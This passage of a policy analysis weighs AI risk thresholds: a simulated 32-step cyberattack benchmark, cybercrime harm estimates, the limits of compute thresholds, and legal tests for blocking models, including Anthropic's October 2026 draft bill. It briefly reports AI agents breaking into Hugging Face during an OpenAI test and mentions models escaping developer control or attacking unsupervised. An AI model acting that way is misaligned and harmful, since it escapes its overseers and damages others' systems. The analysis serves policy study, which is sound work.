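For cyberattacks, the proposal relies on a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at least some of the time, using no more than 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Models released before 2026 never completed it. In the first successful tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both would have needed stronger safeguards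 under the proposal. OpenAI classified its model as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to trigger.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't trigger the rule. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so a single success in ten attempts still triggers the rule. Missing a dangerous model is probably the bigger problem. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 8%.

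The proposal also estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime losses, which would be roughly $500 billion without AI. To keep the added losses below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them, for example by checking customers' identities and blocking misuse. Anterola and colleagues call most of their inputs illustrative, and they caution against comparing the result directly with SB 53, whose $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from ordinary crimes such as phishing, none of which is close to a catastrophe.

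Anterola and colleagues justify the proposed threshold by the change from no completed attacks to some, not by this calculation, and write that it would stand even if the harm estimates changed. This makes the threshold easier to defend, but leaves open whether a model just above it poses an unacceptable risk.

The calculation also covers only harm from people who misuse a model. By that measure, only keeping a model inside the company clearly stayed within the acceptable range. For the Hugging Face breach, the number of attempts in the formula would have been zero, because no criminal was involved.

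### Biological weapons, AI research and broader harms

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose no numerical threshold because the evidence is too thin. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. AI helps most with information, while obtaining materials and spreading a pathogen are physical problems. They argue that even extensive help with information may not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical stages remain very difficult.

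A model that raises the chance of a successful attack only slightly in absolute terms can still add many expected deaths. Suppose a model raises the success rate for planning an attack from 30% to 90%, and the other stages together succeed 1% of the time. The overall chance of success rises from 0.3% to 0.9%. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the model adds 6,000 expected deaths per attempt.

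Deriving a threshold from a definition of harm works even less well for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research does not lead to harm by one particular route. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold based on the rate of AI progress, which does not require a definition of catastrophe. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which it clarified in April 2026, does not require one either, because it concerns AI doubling the rate of progress (Anthropic, 2026).

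*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds for much more than attacks, and defines intolerable risk to include inequality, severe harm to human rights and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". It recommends comparing a model with a suitable base case and distinguishing minimal from substantial increases in risk. It also recommends wide safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because waiting for perfect ones could mean setting them after the harm has happened.

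This breadth makes thresholds harder to set. For discrimination, a regulator could at least compare how often a model and a human recruiter reject equally qualified applicants. An unwelcome change in values has no obvious unit of measurement, and people will disagree about whether a given change is unwelcome. A developer could discuss such a risk in a report but could hardly calculate a threshold for it.

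### What compute thresholds miss

Legislators can avoid most of these calculations by regulating models according to training computation. The developer knows the figure in advance, and larger models tend to be more capable. However, SB 53's computation threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations does not follow from its harm threshold of 50 deaths.

One problem with a computation threshold is that developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. The later model will fall below California's threshold, which today's model exceeds, although both can carry out the same attacks.

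A model's abilities also depend on how people use it. In the simulated network attack, letting models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get more out of the same model. The software around the model also matters. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of coordinated AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. A law based only on the training of each model would not account for what the agents could do together.

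Raman and colleagues add that smaller, specialised tools can cause significant harm. AI tools for designing proteins, for example, could help with stages of a biological attack that a chatbot cannot help with. Training computation also does not reflect whether a developer keeps a model to itself, sells access to it or publishes its parameters. This choice greatly affects the risk, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

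Excluding a dangerous model from a compute threshold is a more serious mistake than including a harmless one, which just means some unnecessary paperwork for the developer. When the threshold excludes a dangerous model, the law may impose no duties at all, however badly the model does on a safety test. The EU can remedy this by designating a model below its threshold, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

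### Whether risk estimates are too uncertain to use

Many people doubt that anyone can estimate the risk from an AI model well enough to base decisions on it. If an estimate is the product of four numbers, and each could be three times too high or too low, the errors could multiply to make the result 81 times too high or too low. Raman and colleagues write that for rare or new catastrophes, an estimate may give only a very broad range and no clear threshold.

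Companies with products to sell also have an interest in low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold may encourage artificially low ones, which a developer could produce without lying by choosing the optimistic end of each range. An outsider would find this hard to prove, but could more easily check whether a model completed a simulated attack.

One reply is that a company has to judge how much risk is acceptable whether or not it estimates that risk. If it allows a model to complete one simulated attack in ten but not two, it has accepted some level of risk. Raman and colleagues similarly write that capability thresholds can implicitly encode a risk tolerance. An explicit estimate at least lets outsiders see which assumption they disagree with, and makes it harder for the company to decide after seeing the test results that the risk was acceptable all along.

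A very uncertain estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. Anterola and colleagues' figure for cybercrime without AI could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If the rest of their model is right, public access adds between about $14 billion and $136 billion in harm, and even the low end is well above $1 billion. The true range is wider, because the number of attacks and the chance that each succeeds are largely the researchers' own guesses. Their result for access limited to vetted customers is less robust, because it can change with the assumptions.

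Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, and should count for more as they improve. That makes sense for setting capability thresholds, since a regulator can consult several experts, add a safety margin and revise the threshold later. It would be much harder to defend fining a company because it estimated a risk of 0.9% and a court estimated 1.1%.

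## When a government may block a model

A government should set a higher threshold for the probability of disaster when blocking a model than when requiring a risk assessment, because an unnecessary ban does far more harm than an unnecessary assessment.

Suppose a model might enable an attack that kills 51 people, a loss of $724 million at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. A $1 million assessment that would lead the developer to prevent the attack is worth its cost if the chance of the attack is above about 0.14%. If preventing the attack requires blocking the model for a month, at a cost of $1 billion to its developer and users, the block is not worth its cost on this calculation even if the attack is certain. For an attack that kills 100,000 people, the same block is worth its cost if the chance is above about 0.07%.

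Few people would accept 51 certain deaths to keep a model on sale, so the calculation is too crude to serve as a legal test. But a legislator who reuses a disclosure law's figure of 50 deaths in a power to block models still has to decide how likely and how soon the deaths must be.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department could not do this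 by itself but would need an order from a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

The numbers in Anthropic's draft come from California's SB 53, but the rest of its test is mostly narrower. The draft requires a risk to be "imminent", which is a much stricter condition than SB 53's "foreseeable and material". It also appears to omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 covers. That would mean the government could not block a model for helping terrorists make a nerve agent, however many people they might kill. The draft may be broader on cyberattacks, because its reported wording, unlike SB 53's, does not require the model to act unsupervised.

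In earlier texts, "imminent" affected only how quickly someone had to act, as in the reporting deadlines of the Great American AI Act draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In its June framework for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggested that an agency could act against models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards. If the risk was also imminent, the agency might impose a temporary remedy before a court ruled. Under the October draft, the government cannot block a model unless the risk is imminent.

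An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The bill's role for courts is one of the framework's options, but its imminence requirement is a significant change.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One of his objections is that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who check the models. In 2024, American courts stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean, but they still usually accept an agency's technical findings if they are reasonable. Under the draft, a judge would have to decide from scratch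 whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. The draft does not require it to consider how the public might suffer without the order. The court would already have found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, which makes the test less one-sided. But the harm from a block is easy to prove and an attack is uncertain, so an explicit instruction to consider only that harm could decide a close case.

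Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is now. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so only the Commerce Department could ask for an order on those grounds. If the department did nothing, a state attorney general with good evidence could not go to court instead.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI criticised the lack of licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. He expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such audits would weaken the department's power to block a model, since it might have little other evidence about what the model can do. Hashim added that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. He did praise the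 draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He noted that the severity threshold came from California law and said it was probably time to re-evaluate it. He offered to discuss blocking further, but his only firm promise was to revise the wording on preemption of state law.

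Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December, but its chief executive proposed a different test on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay sets out principles for legislation, including a power to block both releases and internal training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". It calls for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland (2026) supported the power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but doubted that anyone could avoid contested judgements, given how poorly people can currently assess the risks. The new test drops the requirements of imminence and 50 deaths, so its effect depends almost entirely on who decides what is unacceptable. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted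 in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), which is hard to reconcile with the October draft's limits on the states.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

What happened to Anthropic in June 2026 helps explain the case for a demanding test. President Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the order to require testing. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, which called the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system.

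Anthropic complied by shutting off access for everyone, according to *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones. The article quotes critics who called the controls "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow one. Whether a model's output counts as protected speech is still disputed, but a court would be much more likely to uphold a block based on specific evidence of serious danger.

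Export-control law also exempts most of the government's decisions under it from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic's customers lost the models for 19 days without any judge first deciding whether the risk justified it. The loss may have put some customers in danger, such as any who were using the models to find flaws in their own networks.

Officials could also use a safety power for other purposes. Earlier in the year, the administration tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Anthropic sued, and LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* records that a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March. That history gives Anthropic good reason to want a judge involved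 before the government can stop its products. An agency that can block a model at will could also win concessions just by threatening to block it. Even Mowshowitz, who rejects the draft, takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially the abuse of threats.

The draft probably would not have prevented the June withdrawal, though. Stanciuc reported that under the draft no other agency or official could suspend a model, but Cimino said that it would not replace export controls. If he is right, the government could still use those controls to withdraw a model without meeting the new test. A very demanding test might even encourage officials to do this when they expected to lose in court, because export controls would be faster and have fewer safeguards.

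Mowshowitz would let the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He points out that American workplace safety law, which Cimino offered as a comparison, is already closer to this than Anthropic's draft. A judge can stop a dangerous practice without first notifying the employer, although such an order lasts no more than five days. A similar rule for AI would let the government act within hours but require it to justify the action within a week. The rule would suit a model that a company runs on its own servers, but not one whose parameters the developer has already published.

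### A weapon that takes two years to build

Suppose a model goes on sale in January 2027 and a group begins using it to develop a biological weapon. The group needs the model for the first six months to plan the work and solve technical problems. It then spends 18 months obtaining equipment and growing the pathogen, and is ready to attack in January 2029.

When the model goes on sale, the attack is two years away, and few people would call it imminent. By December 2028 it is imminent, but the group has not needed the model since mid-2027. If "imminent" means that the deaths must be close, the government gains the power to block the model only after blocking it could no longer stop this attack.

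A court could instead ask whether the risk, not the deaths, is imminent. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, the US Supreme Court required "a threat which is present now", even if people would feel its effects only later. On that reading, the model poses an imminent risk from its first day on sale. But requiring imminence would then add little, because almost any model with a foreseeable risk would meet the requirement.

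Other safety laws define imminence by comparison with a slower procedure. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the risk from a chemical is imminent if it is likely to injure people before an ordinary rule could protect them. This test works because the Environmental Protection Agency can write such rules. Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department no power to write rules on which models are safe, so the only slower procedure would be a new Act of Congress. If Congress would take more than two years to pass one, the weapon would count as imminent, but a judge might not want to base a decision on a forecast of how fast Congress works.

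A cyberattack may do its harm before the government can complete this procedure. An evaluator would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk, and the department would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge. An unsupervised model might attack a power grid well before the hearing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had finished before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

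A better condition might be that waiting would make the harm much harder to prevent. This would cover the weapon that takes two years to build, since the group would learn what it needed in the first few months. It would also cover a developer about to publish a dangerous model's parameters, even if no one was planning an attack yet. It would exclude a risk that the developer could fix next month with no loss of safety.

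### Other ways to stop a release

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left the first decision to the developer, which had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that broke these rules. Neither rule depended on how soon the harm might occur, so a weapon that took two years to build would have counted. Reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law, concerns the developer's conduct, but a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model. The separate ban on unreasonable risk was meant to cover that case.

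New York's original RAISE Act had a similar ban, but amendments in March 2026 removed it before it took effect. New York can still penalise a developer for breaking the Act's disclosure rules, but the Act no longer forbids releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous. The original ban might not have covered the two-year weapon anyway, since it applied to a human attack only if the attack was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

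*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would replace the single threshold with a graded scale. American agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check that the safeguards were in place. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and an implementation plan.

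It is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A biosafety level 4 laboratory may work with the Ebola virus because it has airlocks, sealed suits and filtered air. A laboratory without them may not, and nobody has to prove that an outbreak is imminent. Similarly, a government might allow a model that could help design a biological weapon on the market only with strict filters and identity checks, so the developer of a blocked model would know what to fix.

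AI has no measurable quantity comparable to radioactivity, so the agencies would have to choose capability tests and decide which results belong at which level. They would face the same uncertainty that companies now face when setting capability thresholds. A scale would also need a top level for models that no known safeguard makes safe enough, and placing a model there would amount to banning it.

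A government can also block a model because its developer has not tested it properly. Anthropic's June framework suggests an agency could stop a developer from deploying further models until it had completed the required independent evaluation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released. Such rules are easy to apply, since a court only has to establish whether the test took place. They do not settle what to do with a model that has completed every test and shown a dangerous ability to design viruses.

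| Design | Ground for stopping a model | Would it cover the two-year weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes |
| Original RAISE Act (2025, later amended) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Doubtful, because of "probable consequence" |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards, or inadequate evaluation | Yes, if an evaluation found the risk |
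| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Unacceptable risk to the public | Probably |
| Graded hazard scale (November 2026) | Safeguards too weak for the model's level | Yes, if the level reflects that capability |

### One definition or two

Legislators could use the same definition of catastrophic risk for disclosure and for blocking. A developer would then assess each model once, and its published assessment would address the question a court might later have to decide. Court rulings on disclosure would also help companies understand when a model may be blocked, and vice versa. With two definitions, a developer might announce that its model poses a catastrophic risk and still sell it lawfully because the risk did not meet the stricter definition for blocking, which many voters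 would find absurd.

The main argument for separate definitions is that when blocking and disclosure share one, narrowing it for blocking tends to narrow disclosure as well. Companies have much more reason to fight over a definition that can take their products off the market, and any exemption they win would also apply to disclosure. Judges may narrow the definition even without lobbying. They usually give a term the same meaning throughout a statute, so a judge who reads "catastrophic risk" narrowly because a ban seems harsh would also reduce what every developer has to disclose.

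Anthropic's draft has a version of this problem, because "imminent" limits both what the government may block and what evaluators must report within 72 hours. An evaluator who discovered in January 2027 that the model could help build the two-year weapon might conclude that the risk was not yet imminent. The 72-hour duty would then not apply, even though early warning would be most useful in this case. A law could easily require the report and leave the decision to block for later.

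*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also treats the definition of harm and the power to act as separate questions. It lists "Define the harms and acceptable risks" and "Power to stop" as two of ten gaps in British regulation. An older American proposal, a model bill from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, combined several triggers in a single law. The bill, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *RTFB*, had risk levels for ordinary regulation and reserved emergency powers for "imminent AI threats".

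Legislators could also keep one definition of the harm and vary the other conditions. Anthropic's June framework uses California's definition of catastrophic risk for disclosure, and allows blocking only if the risk is also significant and remains after safeguards. A developer would have to disclose that its model could help make a biological weapon, but could keep selling the model if an evaluator found that its filters reduced the risk enough. This avoids most of the confusion of having two definitions. Its weakness is that blocking depends heavily on how "significant" is interpreted. A 1% chance of 51 deaths and a 1% chance of a million deaths are both chances of a catastrophe under the California definition, but only the second clearly justifies taking a widely used model off the market.
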